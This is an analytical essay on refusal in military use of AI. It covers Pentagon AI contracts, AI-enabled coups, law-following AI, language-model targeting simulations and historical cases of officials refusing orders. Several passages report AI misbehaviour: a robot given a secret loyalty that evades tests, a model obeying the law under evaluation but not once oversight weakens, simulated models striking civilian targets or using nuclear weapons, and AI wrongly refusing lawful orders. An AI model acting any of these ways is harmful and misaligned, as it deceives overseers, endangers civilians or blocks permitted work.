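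OpenAI has claimed that its contract locks in the current laws on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, based on the contract's published wording and Supreme Court precedent. If they are right, the Pentagon could loosen the contract's limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its own directive.

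The technical terms are stricter. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. A drone swarm that loses its radio link therefore could not run on one of these models, although the army could still use one to plan the attack. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters and can update them.

| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
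| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Prohibited only where law or policy requires human control |
| Other military work | Many uses allowed | All lawful purposes |
| Company's control once the model is in use | None | Runs and updates safety filters |

OpenAI's contract thus has weaker wording but leaves the company more control. OpenAI argues that this protects better than a usage policy, and a filter can stop a request that a contract only forbids. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message to employees, but he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the filters block.

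Google began supplying image recognition for Project Maven in 2017. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

Google dropped that promise in February 2025, and that December its Gemini model became the first on GenAI.mil. Under Hegseth's January order, any new Pentagon contract for Google's AI must include the "any lawful use" clause. Some Google staff still disagree with that approach. Employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the appeals court.

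### The president's rules for suppliers

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, addresses refusal by suppliers. According to the White House, it requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

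As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. Agency heads can make exceptions lasting up to a year and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The ban on disabling a system is easy to defend, since no army would buy a tank whose maker could stop the engine during a battle. The ban would not have changed much for Anthropic, which had no way to disable its system, but it might for OpenAI. A company that can update a filter can prevent some uses of its model, so OpenAI may now need the government's approval for changes it once expected to make on its own.

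The scope of the rule on ending contracts is less clear. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". A company that states its limits before signing has not disabled anything, and the Pentagon can read the terms and buy from another supplier. But an agency could argue that a contractual ban also gives a company the power to "prevent use". The same policies forbid using AI for unlawful surveillance. They also require AI to be reliable, so in theory an agency could also end a contract because a supplier's model was too unreliable.

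In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. He wants Congress to set the limits. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

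### Does refusal matter when a rival will sell?

Google's withdrawal in 2018 did not stop Project Maven, because other companies took over. Google kept its engineers out of that work for some years, which mattered to many of them, but the Pentagon still got its targeting system. In 2026, a replacement for Anthropic appeared within hours.

The more companies that can supply AI for an autonomous weapon, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse. If each company independently had a hypothetical 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be 49 percent with two companies but only 17 percent with five. The June memorandum directs agencies to speed up the adoption of advanced models from several companies, which protects the armed forces against a single supplier's failure but also makes any one company's refusal less effective.

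Punishing a company for refusing makes it even less likely that all of them will refuse. If the treatment of Anthropic cut each company's chance of refusing from 70 to 50 percent, all five would refuse only 3 percent of the time. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. But the 3 percent figure holds only if companies decide independently, and a refusal by one may encourage others, especially if their employees are hard to replace and share the objection.

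A refusal can also make a weapon worse. If Anthropic's model would mistake two tractors in a hundred for armoured vehicles and its replacement would mistake four, the refusal doubles the number of farmers at risk. This is a strong objection to refusing when the army is certain to field the weapon anyway. It is weaker if the company with the better model says that no current model is good enough, because supplying it might persuade officials that the weapon is ready.

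Anthropic's refusal made the argument public. The lawsuits forced officials to produce emails and memoranda that would normally have stayed private, and anyone can now read parts of OpenAI's terms. There is much less evidence that the refusal has delayed any weapon.

The company also kept some bargaining power because its products were hard to do without. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

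## What is lost or gained when machines replace the people who could refuse?

When one AI company refuses to work with the Pentagon, another can take its place. Soldiers and staff officers have been harder to replace, and a leader who wants to use force illegally has had to win over enough of them. AI that does their work could remove that obstacle. Such AI could also refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, but only if someone builds it to refuse and the people giving the orders cannot change it.

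### The argument about coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that a few people cannot seize a state by themselves, because they need many others to fight, pass on orders and keep the government running. The paper argues that some of those people refuse, which can make the attempt fail. It warns that AI systems loyal to one leader could do enough of the work that such refusals would no longer stop the attempt.

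The paper describes two other dangers. A developer could give a military robot a secret loyalty that security tests don't detect, and the robot could later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to an AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than anyone else can.

Fear of punishment also restrains people who might carry out an illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system has no prison sentence to fear. The paper calls an AI agent a "henchman" if it serves its user loyally and obeys the law only when breaking it would harm that user's interests. In the paper's scenario, set in 2032, a president losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Any human team would recognise this order as manifestly unlawful, and each member could refuse it, warn the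 victim or testify later.

### Moscow in 1991 and Beijing in 1989

On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB announced that it had taken power. It had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and claimed he was too ill to govern. Tanks drove into Moscow, but Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plan to storm the building relied on Alpha, a KGB special forces unit. Alpha's officers inspected the site, concluded they would have to kill a great many people, and refused. The defence minister withdrew the troops on 21 August.

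The refusal was one of several reasons the coup failed. The plotters had also neglected to arrest Yeltsin, and several senior generals were waiting to see who would win. Alpha's officers told their story after Yeltsin's victory, when it made them look good. Still, although the committee formally controlled the army, the police and the KGB, it could not get them to storm one building.

In Beijing two years earlier, the Chinese leadership had overcome a general's refusal. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, would not lead his troops into the city against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Crowds blocked the first columns in the streets. The leadership then brought in more troops from around the country, and on the night of 3 June, troops including Xu's old army shot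 their way to the square, killing at least several hundred people.

The massacre needed thousands of soldiers, as the argument about coups assumes, but it did not need any particular general. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader needs five willing units and can call on twenty, each with an independent 30 percent chance of refusing. The operation fails only if at least sixteen refuse, which would happen about once in 180,000 attempts. Even if each unit has a 70 percent chance of refusing, the operation fails only 24 percent of the time. But if only one unit can do the job, as the plotters in Moscow seem to have believed about Alpha, that same chance of refusal makes the operation fail 70 percent of the time.

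Real units do not decide independently. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to be on the side they expect to win, so a visible refusal can set off others. This makes human refusal a stronger but less predictable check than the calculation suggests.

### What would obedient machines change?

In the same example, five units of obedient machines would be enough for the leader, whatever the other fifteen units did. The machines would only have to replace enough of the army to do the work that people refuse.

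How many people a leader still needs depends on the crime. A few operators with several swarms of drones could kill a crowd, and they could do so soon if the drones targeted people instead of vehicles. Seizing a country takes much more work, including occupying ministries, guarding prisoners, running power stations and persuading tax officials to keep working. People also still have to arm and repair the drones. Davidson and colleagues are mostly concerned with future AI that could do nearly all of this. O'Keefe and colleagues note that robots have improved more slowly than software, so a leader could probably replace planners and analysts before guards and mechanics.

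Obedient machines could also prevent some crimes, because they do not shoot prisoners out of revenge or fire at a car out of fear. Many coups begin when officers disobey a lawful government, so a government whose weapons obeyed only lawful authority would have less to fear from its generals. The danger is that these weapons would also obey an illegal order from the person with lawful authority.

### When an AI agent proposes the attack

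Many people shape an attack before anyone fires. Analysts decide which reports to believe, and planners use those reports to draw up a list of targets. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents built on language models will leave the person who approves the attack with very little to judge. Such an agent takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses tools such as databases and drones, and keeps adjusting its plan until it reaches the goal.

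Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with this, but the Pentagon clearly wants it. Besides running its Agent Network project, it announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that would let people command groups of unmanned vehicles in plain language.

Suppose the brigade commander tells an agent to find the armoured vehicles that threaten a bridge. A drone's camera shows four vehicles, a patrol has reported a "small convoy", and the sender of an intercepted message has asked for fuel for a larger number of trucks. The agent has to work out whether these are the same vehicles. It can send another drone to look without asking anyone. It may accept a weaker match than usual because, according to its records, tree shade made a real enemy vehicle look a different colour last week. Then it puts one target on the screen with a confidence score of 94 percent, and the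 commander approves the attack.

By the time the commander sees the score, the agent has already decided which evidence counted, how much was enough and when to consult a person. If a patrol mentioned a tractor, the commander may never hear of it. Automation bias would make this worse, but even a commander who distrusts the score has nothing to compare it with.

Davidovic proposes a modest test: human judgment must be a key part of the explanation for why an army attacked one target and not another. She thinks these AI agents fail it. Judgment during design and testing comes too early, since the agents' plans and memory keep changing. Supervising them in real time would take another AI, because no person could follow all the steps. She concludes that, for the foreseeable future, armies cannot justifiably use such agents to combine intelligence for lethal attacks, although she considers a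 ban unrealistic.

Commanders have always depended on staff to filter information for them, but a commander can question an analyst, and the analyst can object, complain to an inspector general or resign. A large staff also makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake.

An AI agent might catch more mistakes than a whole staff of analysts, because it can compare every target with every available map and its attention doesn't lapse. Replacing the analysts could therefore reduce mistakes but also leave fewer people who can object when a wrongful attack is deliberate. An army that counts only mistakes would overlook the loss of those people's objections.

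Davidovic goes too far when she suggests that written rules for consulting a person do little good because a language model would interpret them. Engineers can put some rules in ordinary software outside the model, such as a lock that rejects any target detected by only one kind of sensor, however the model describes it. The army could also require the agent to show the approver the best evidence against its own proposal. The approver's screen would then at least have shown the tractor.

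### Machines that decline unlawful orders

In the 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, software that would block any shot that broke rules its designers had derived from the law of war. A simple version could check a target's coordinates against a list of hospitals and schools. It would stop a commander who deliberately aimed at a listed hospital, but it would not have protected the school in Minab if its list came from the database that labeled the school a military site.

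O'Keefe and colleagues propose a more flexible approach called law-following AI. Language models can already read statutes and court decisions, so engineers would not have to translate each law into code. They would train an agent to serve its users loyally within the law and to refuse illegal actions even when users demand them. The requirement would matter most in government work and for basic laws, such as the constitution and the main criminal prohibitions. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that governments should verify this behaviour before giving an agent any power.

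The idea suits a small drone less well than an agent that plans attacks. Software that recognises one model of armoured vehicle cannot assess whether an attack is proportionate, so the drone would depend on a lawful decision by the person or system that launched it.

Shared software could make a machine's refusal more powerful than a person's. When Xu refused, his superiors found another general. Suppose all twenty units in the earlier example ran the same software, and it had a 70 percent chance of refusing a particular order. If it refused, the leader would have no other unit to turn to, so the operation would fail 70 percent of the time instead of 24 percent. Shared software is also dangerous, because if it obeys, none of the twenty units will refuse.

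All of this depends on who can change the software. Xu's superiors could dismiss him but could not change his conscience, whereas a leader who controls a model's training can remove its refusals and load the new version onto every drone. Requiring two people to sign each version would help only if one of them did not answer to that leader.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check outside the AI agent. Each agent, including an autonomous weapon, would be registered to an identifiable person or organisation. A separate system would compare the agent's actions with the applicable law as they happened, and could revoke the agent's authority. A leader could not remove this check by retraining the agent, but would have a strong reason to take over the registry. The paper proposes an independent registry and lists its governance among the open questions.

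### Whose reading of the law?

A machine that follows the law needs a way to decide what the law is when lawyers disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own reasoning, but worry that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule. But many legal rules that bind the executive seldom come before a court, and neither do most decisions about whom to attack in a war.

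The president and the Justice Department normally interpret the law for the executive branch. The department overruled a senior military lawyer who thought the boat strikes were unlawful. An AI that had to accept the department's reading would have carried out the strikes, while one that followed its own reading might have refused. But then a software company's training choices would have counted for more than the judgment of the government's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an AI to reject the president's interpretation.

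Giving judges the final decision creates a different problem, because a single ruling could change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen district judges hear such cases first. That would spread the power among more judges, but a panel could not rule in the forty minutes before a commander has to decide.

Even people who like the idea of law-following AI have not settled these questions. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to record a consensus.

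### Mistaken refusals and false information

A machine that refuses unlawful orders will also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose an army gives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and its AI refuses 95 percent of the unlawful orders and 2 percent of the lawful ones. It will block nine or ten unlawful orders and about 200 lawful ones. Commanders who see twenty mistaken refusals for every correct one will demand an override, but if they control it themselves, it would let them push through the unlawful orders too. The army could give the override to a lawyer or officer outside their chain of command, though this would cause some delay.

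An enemy can also exploit refusals. If enemy troops learn that the drones never attack vehicles marked with a red cross, they can paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Misusing the emblem is illegal, but the ammunition that gets through can still kill soldiers. Such tricks fool people too, but the same trick will probably keep working on all drones that share software until engineers fix the flaw.

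Deception by a machine's own side is a bigger problem for the hope that the machine could stop a coup. The Soviet committee said that the president was ill and the vice president had taken over his duties, which would have been lawful if true. A law-following machine would have had to discover that this was a lie while relying on the committee for its information. Alpha's officers did not have to settle the constitutional question to refuse, because they could see the crowd they would have to kill.

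Testers also cannot be sure that a machine will keep refusing once it is in service. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) is more optimistic about fitting law-following agents into existing law than about building them. It warns that a model may follow the law during evaluation and stop when oversight weakens.

### How do language models choose targets in simulations?

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three commercial models in a simulated air war: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, the same model played all six unnamed countries. The simulation lasted 14 turns, and on each turn a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, 10 each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

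The menu offered five military targets, five civilian ones and five "dual-use" ones, such as bridges and power stations, which an army may lawfully attack in some circumstances. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths for each civilian and dual-use target from the average of three real attacks. The estimates included 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee camp and 210 for a hospital.

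All three models chose some civilian targets. Drinkall reports breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent, which would fit 5 and 20 of a model's 30 simulations. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Estimated deaths per civilian or dual-use strike averaged 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, that average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have missed this increase.

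These numbers are small compared with the 252 actions that six countries could take in each simulation, with three actions each on 14 turns. Choosing at random from the menu would produce 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA avoided most of them. But an officer who chose to bomb a refugee camp only once in a long war would still be a war criminal, and a planning system that armies use thousands of times could recommend many such strikes even at a low rate.

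The average death score can also mislead, because it leaves out attacks on military targets and doesn't reflect how many strikes a model made. A model that bombed only one hospital would score 210, while one that bombed a hundred power stations would score 10, despite killing nearly five times as many people.

Drinkall's comparison is better evidence about differences between models than about what any of them would do in a war. The models faced the same situations, so the gap between LLaMA and Gemini suggests that an army's choice of supplier could affect how many civilians it endangers. But the death estimates are rough, the models had no military training, and choosing a strike from a menu harms no one, so a model may treat the exercise as a game. The simulation also had no commander to reject a proposal, and Drinkall stresses that the law of armed conflict binds people, not language models.

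GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 are also old. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of them. Payne was studying escalation, so the result does not show whether newer models are more careful about civilian targets, but it gives little reason to assume that better models are more restrained.

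Drinkall reports that Mavi and colleagues (2025) tested refusal directly by giving models openly unlawful orders to attack and counting how often they refused. Drinkall thinks this is useful but not enough, because a model can refuse an order to bomb a hospital and still drift towards civilian targets when it plans a campaign itself. An army would need both kinds of test, and a third that neither study provides, in which a commander lies to the model about who is in a target building.

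## Should anyone count on an individual to refuse?

An army can give an AI model a thousand unlawful orders and count its refusals, but it can't test its officers that way. It can ask them what they would do, but Hofling's study of nurses showed that such answers poorly predict what people do. In *Breaking Ranks*, the Marine officer Andrew Milburn (2010) reports that all 20 senior officers surveyed at the Marine Corps War College said they would disobey even a lawful order in some circumstances.

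There is still a good case for valuing refusal. People who write rules can't foresee everything, and the person on the scene may be the only one who notices something is wrong. Milburn adds that voters, Congress and the courts sometimes can't act in time, so an officer may be the only person able to prevent a calamity. And a leader who expects people to refuse might never give the order.

An official's refusal may be valuable, but it is risky to rely on one. Known refusals may not be typical, and superiors can replace an official who refuses. The official is also unelected, and an enemy who expects refusals may be harder to deter.

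### The refusals nobody hears about

Melvin Laird, President Nixon's first defense secretary, twice stalled to try to avoid carrying out an order. In September 1970, Palestinian hijackers were holding about 180 people at a desert airstrip in Jordan. According to Laird's authorized biography, as retold in MPR News' *On the death of Melvin Laird* (2016), Nixon telephoned late at night, slurring his words, and told him to bomb the hijackers with jets from an aircraft carrier. Laird thought a raid would only kill the hostages. He told Nixon the weather was unsuitable, which he later admitted was an excuse, according to PBS's *1970 Hijackings*. "I didn't have a big argument about it," he told his biographer. "I just didn't do it." All the hostages were free by the end of the month.

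A year earlier, stalling had failed. Nixon wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into pressuring North Vietnam, so he ordered a nuclear alert. Laird made excuses about exercises and readiness and hoped Nixon would forget, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016). Nixon persisted, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew to the edge of Soviet territory. One came dangerously close to an accident.

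Someone who knows only the 1970 story will overestimate how well stalling works. Most discussions of refusal also leave out the bomber crews of 1969, who complied with an order that the defense secretary thought dangerous. Hardly anyone remembers them because no war followed.

Selection of this kind can badly distort the record. Suppose officers refuse 200 orders that look dangerous. Twenty refusals prevent a disaster, and the other 180 are mistaken or make no difference. If half of the 20 become public but only one in 60 of the others does, people will hear of ten good refusals and three bad ones. Refusing will seem to have been right 77 percent of the time, when it was right only 10 percent of the time.

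Mistaken refusals are hard to find partly because superiors overrule most objections before they become refusals. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver, 2011) describes an objection that may have been mistaken. In 2006, President George W. Bush's main commanders advised him against sending more troops to Iraq. Bush sent them anyway, and violence there fell sharply over the next two years. Historians still argue about how much the extra troops contributed to the decline, and Feaver worked in Bush's White House at the time. But if the commanders had been able to block the decision, people might now consider their refusal wise, because nobody would have seen the alternative.

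Authors who favour one side can also choose cases that support it. Duck of Minerva's *Being Wrong* (2011) complains that Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command*, a well-known book about civilian leaders who overruled their generals, has no chapter on leaders who overruled good military advice. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Matthew Moten objects that a book by Mark Perry criticises officers who failed to stand up to civilians but doesn't ask whether the world would be better if officers said no to them more often.

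Refusals can do more good than harm even if few of them are right. If one in ten prevents a disaster, refusing is worthwhile as long as a disaster is more than nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal. As with extra reviewers, a nuclear launch easily meets that condition, but a drone attack may not. Some good refusals also never become public, such as when an officer quietly talks a commander out of an order. An army therefore can't use the famous cases to estimate how often its people will refuse when they should, or how often their refusals will be right.

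### What if someone else signs?

Suppose one of the three officials who must approve the swarm of forty drones for service has read the test reports. Fielding the drones now carries a 4 percent risk of disaster, such as a mistaken attack that starts a war. Six months of repairs would cut the risk to 1 percent. The official refuses to sign, so the defense secretary finds a successor, who has an 80 percent chance of approving the drones at once and a 20 percent chance of waiting for the repairs.

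The risk after the refusal is 0.8 × 4 percent plus 0.2 × 1 percent, or 3.4 percent. A refusal that held would have reduced the risk by three percentage points, but this one reduces it by only 0.6, and the official has lost a job. The refusal is still worth something. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, a 0.6-point reduction saves 60 lives on average, more than most officials will save by any other single decision.

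The result of a refusal depends on what the successor does. Milburn warns that a replacement may carry out an order in a way that causes greater harm. If the successor also drops the limits on where commanders may use the drones, so that fielding them carries a 5 percent risk, the overall risk becomes 4.2 percent and the refusal has made things worse.

The official might also do better by bargaining. Suppose the secretary would agree to ban the drones near villages if the official signed, and the ban would cut the risk to 3 percent. Signing would then be safer than refusing. But the official could find a similar reason to sign every time, and a later official could drop the ban as soon as a commander made an urgent request.

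A refusal does much more if it changes what the successor can do. Suppose it forces an independent review that has an even chance of stopping a successor who would otherwise approve the drones at once. The chance that the drones enter service without repairs then falls from 80 to 40 percent. If the refusal also becomes public, and attention from Congress halves that chance again, it falls to 20 percent.

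| What happens | Chance of fielding without repairs | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The official approves | 100% | 4% |
| The official refuses and a successor decides freely | 80% | 3.4% |
| The refusal forces a review | 40% | 2.2% |
| The refusal forces a review and becomes public | 20% | 1.6% |
| The refusal holds | 0% | 1% |

So the official should care a lot about what happens after the refusal. Publicity could also backfire, because a secretary who doesn't want to look weak may push the weapon through faster. If publicity raised the chance of immediate approval from 80 to 90 percent, the risk would be 3.7 percent, and a quiet refusal would have been better.

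Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor shows that officials who refuse an order can be replaced, but also that their refusal can attract publicity. In October 1973 he ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson, who had briefly been defense secretary after Laird, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy also refused, and the third man in line carried out the order that evening. The two refusals saved the prosecutor's job for only a few hours. But the public was so angry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who won the court case over the White House tapes. Two refusals on the same evening were hard to hide, and the newspapers were already following Watergate. An argument over drone software might be easier to hide and get less press attention, especially if the test reports are secret.

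American rules on autonomous weapons do little to help a refusal outlast the official who made it. A successor's approval isn't a waiver, so Congress might learn of it only from the Pentagon's annual report. Under Directive 3000.09, a previous refusal also doesn't by itself require a new review.

An official's ability to refuse also depends on their standing, and few are as well protected as Laird was. He had served 16 years in the House of Representatives, and the OSD Historical Office's *Melvin Laird and Nixon's Quest for a Post-Vietnam Foreign Policy* reports that he had friends in the news media and strong support in both parties in Congress. Dismissing him would have done Nixon serious political damage. Before taking the job, Laird had also made Nixon let him choose his own subordinates, so Nixon could not have been sure that the next person down would be more obedient.

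Milburn thinks an officer who resigns silently is unlikely to change a leader's mind. He also thinks senior officers owe it to their subordinates, who can't resign to avoid a war, to use the privilege of resigning for more than easing their own consciences. That is a reasonable standard for the official with the test reports too. If the official is going to lose the job for refusing, they should at least leave signed reasons that the successor has to answer.

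### Who gave the refuser the right to decide?

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who described the always/never dilemma, argues that elected leaders have "a right to be wrong". He and the historian Richard Kohn wrote a 2021 article that National Defense University includes in its course materials for senior leaders. They argue that civilians are in charge because voters can choose and remove them, whether or not the civilians are wiser than the generals. They say officers should give unwelcome advice, but undermine the process if they hide options or information to get their own way.

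Milburn accepts that civilians may direct and dismiss officers, but he denies that officers must always obey. American officers swear to support the Constitution and, unlike enlisted troops, do not promise to obey orders. He concludes that they have a duty to disobey even a lawful order if it is likely to harm the country, the armed forces or the troops under them, and its benefits don't clearly outweigh that harm. He doesn't expect many refusals, because generals value their positions and will seldom risk their careers.

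Yingling (2010), an Army officer, answered in *Breaking Ranks?* that no other liberty is safe for long unless the armed forces stay under civilian authority. Milburn's test also has a problem, because a general who thought a ceasefire would get soldiers killed could use the test to justify fighting on. Limiting the duty to refuse to cover only orders to attack would deal with that case, but refusing to attack can also leave an ally defenceless.

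Looking back over thirty years, Feaver (2025) writes in *Right or Wrong?* that he was right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice, and that his principle strains military professionalism.

By either man's standard, Defense Secretary Laird handled Nixon's order badly in 1970. Laird was a civilian, but the voters had chosen Nixon. He blamed the weather and hid his objection, so Nixon had no reason to reconsider, insist or dismiss him. Milburn calls this kind of foot-dragging "hubris without moral courage", although a third of the officers he surveyed favoured indirect methods that included it.

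The best defence of Laird is that stalling showed whether Nixon meant what he said. In 1969 Nixon persisted and got his alert. In 1970, two days after the call, he put the 82nd Airborne Division on partial alert and sent transport planes to Turkey, so he was still managing the crisis and could have ordered the raid again. If a president slurs an order at night and doesn't repeat it in the morning, waiting may respect his authority more than obeying would. But Laird could have got the same delay honestly by saying he wanted to talk to the Joint Chiefs first.

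It is less clear what James Schlesinger did in Nixon's last weeks in 1974. Literary Hub's *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again* describes a request that the Joint Chiefs call him about any "unusual orders". Blaine Taylor quotes Schlesinger as saying that every order from the White House had to come to him directly. Axios' *First look* (2022) cites an unnamed officer who remembered a blunt message specifically about nuclear orders.

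Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, both spoke about the story. A History News Network article therefore goes too far in objecting that the story rests on an unnamed Pentagon official and that no documents support it. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office also credits Schlesinger with making sure that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. But nobody had to refuse such an order, so it is impossible to say whether the arrangement would have worked.

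Whether Schlesinger overstepped depends on the kind of order. Orders to troops were supposed to pass through the defense secretary, and Brown said the normal process would have kept a president from sending one without their knowledge, so Schlesinger was asking people to follow the rules. But the secretary had no place in the chain of command for nuclear orders. If a commander had delayed a launch until Schlesinger agreed, he would have had a veto that no law gave the secretary.

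General Mark Milley had a weaker claim than Schlesinger because he was a serving officer whose job was to advise. In 2021, he asked officers to call him about any launch order and had each of them agree aloud, which he reportedly considered "an oath", according to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa that The Japan Times (2021) summarises. He later told senators that he knew he was outside the chain of command and had a duty to keep the president informed. If the officers understood the calls as a way for him to inform the president, President Trump would have heard one more opinion before a launch. If they thought they needed Milley's consent, an unelected general could have overruled the president.

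Schlesinger and Milley both acted in secret, so they avoided the personal risk that Milburn relies on to keep officers careful. The Washington Post reported on Schlesinger's precautions two weeks after Nixon resigned, according to The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History*. Acting openly would have been more democratic, but it might have got either man dismissed when he thought he was most needed. Legally requiring a second person's approval, as Senator Udall suggested, would avoid the choice between secrecy and risking dismissal, and Congress could debate it in calmer times.

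An official who won't approve an unreliable weapon for service has a much stronger case for refusing than any of these three. Directive 3000.09 calls for that official's judgment, and the defense secretary can see the refusal, dispute it and find someone else. The democratic objection is far stronger against an operator who refuses a lawful order to switch the drones on, because no rule gives the operator that choice.

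### Would an enemy stop believing the threat?

The Air Force had reason to fear that an enemy might risk an attack if it thought launch crews would question their orders, as Major Hering did. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka explored what deterrence requires of people with a conscience.

Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Retaliating after an attack would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows this would be wrong. It can't safely bluff, because the enemy might find out through spies or leaks, so it has to really intend to retaliate. That intention will very probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody will have to act on it.

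He draws three paradoxes from this. It can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong. A rational and good person can't form that intention, because they see conclusive reasons against ever acting on it. So it may be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves until they are willing to retaliate. A leader who can't do that could hand the decision to people eager for revenge, or to a machine programmed to strike back automatically.

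Hering would have been a poor choice for Kavka's nation. Kavka argues that people who already intend to retaliate may do wrong by giving up that intention. If he is right, teaching launch crews to question their orders could make an enemy attack more likely.

But Kavka expected few real situations to meet all his conditions, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis agreed with him about the paradoxes but stressed that not every case of deterrence involves them.

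Deterrence can also work when retaliation is uncertain, if the punishment is terrible enough. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack that goes unpunished and lose 1,000 if the other side retaliates. The attacker should expect a net loss as long as the chance of retaliation is above about 1 percent, so even a 50 percent chance that crews refuse should not tempt a rational attacker. If the attacker would lose only 50, the chance of retaliation has to be above about 17 percent. Possible refusals therefore weaken small threats more than large ones, and they matter most against an enemy already inclined to gamble.

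It also matters when the crews would refuse to retaliate. Kavka's argument applies only if the risk of doing the wrong thing is small. A machine that retaliates automatically, or a zealot who wants to retaliate, increases that risk because either may respond to a false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed. Crews who would question an unconfirmed warning but retaliate after a real explosion would weaken the threat only slightly.

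The deterrence objection is much weaker when an official refuses to approve an unreliable weapon for service than when one refuses to punish an attack, because the army can still retaliate with everything else it has. A faulty weapon deters an enemy only until the enemy learns of the fault. It may even provoke an attack, because a threat deters only if the enemy can stay safe by holding back. If the drones might start a war by accident whatever the enemy does, the enemy has a reason to destroy them first.

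The objection is stronger for a small country that expects an invasion within months and has no other weapon that could stop it, because the invasion might come during the six months of repairs. The official then has to weigh the 3 percentage points of risk that the repairs would remove against the extra chance of being invaded. If fielding the drones at once would cut the chance of an equally bad invasion from 20 to 10 percent, the official should probably approve them despite their faults.

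In the example of the dismissed official, publicity cut the risk from 2.2 to 1.6 percent, but it could also reveal to an enemy that the drones don't work yet. The official could send the details to the congressional defence committees in a classified letter and say in public only that the approval is on hold. The enemy would learn about the delay but not which fault to exploit.
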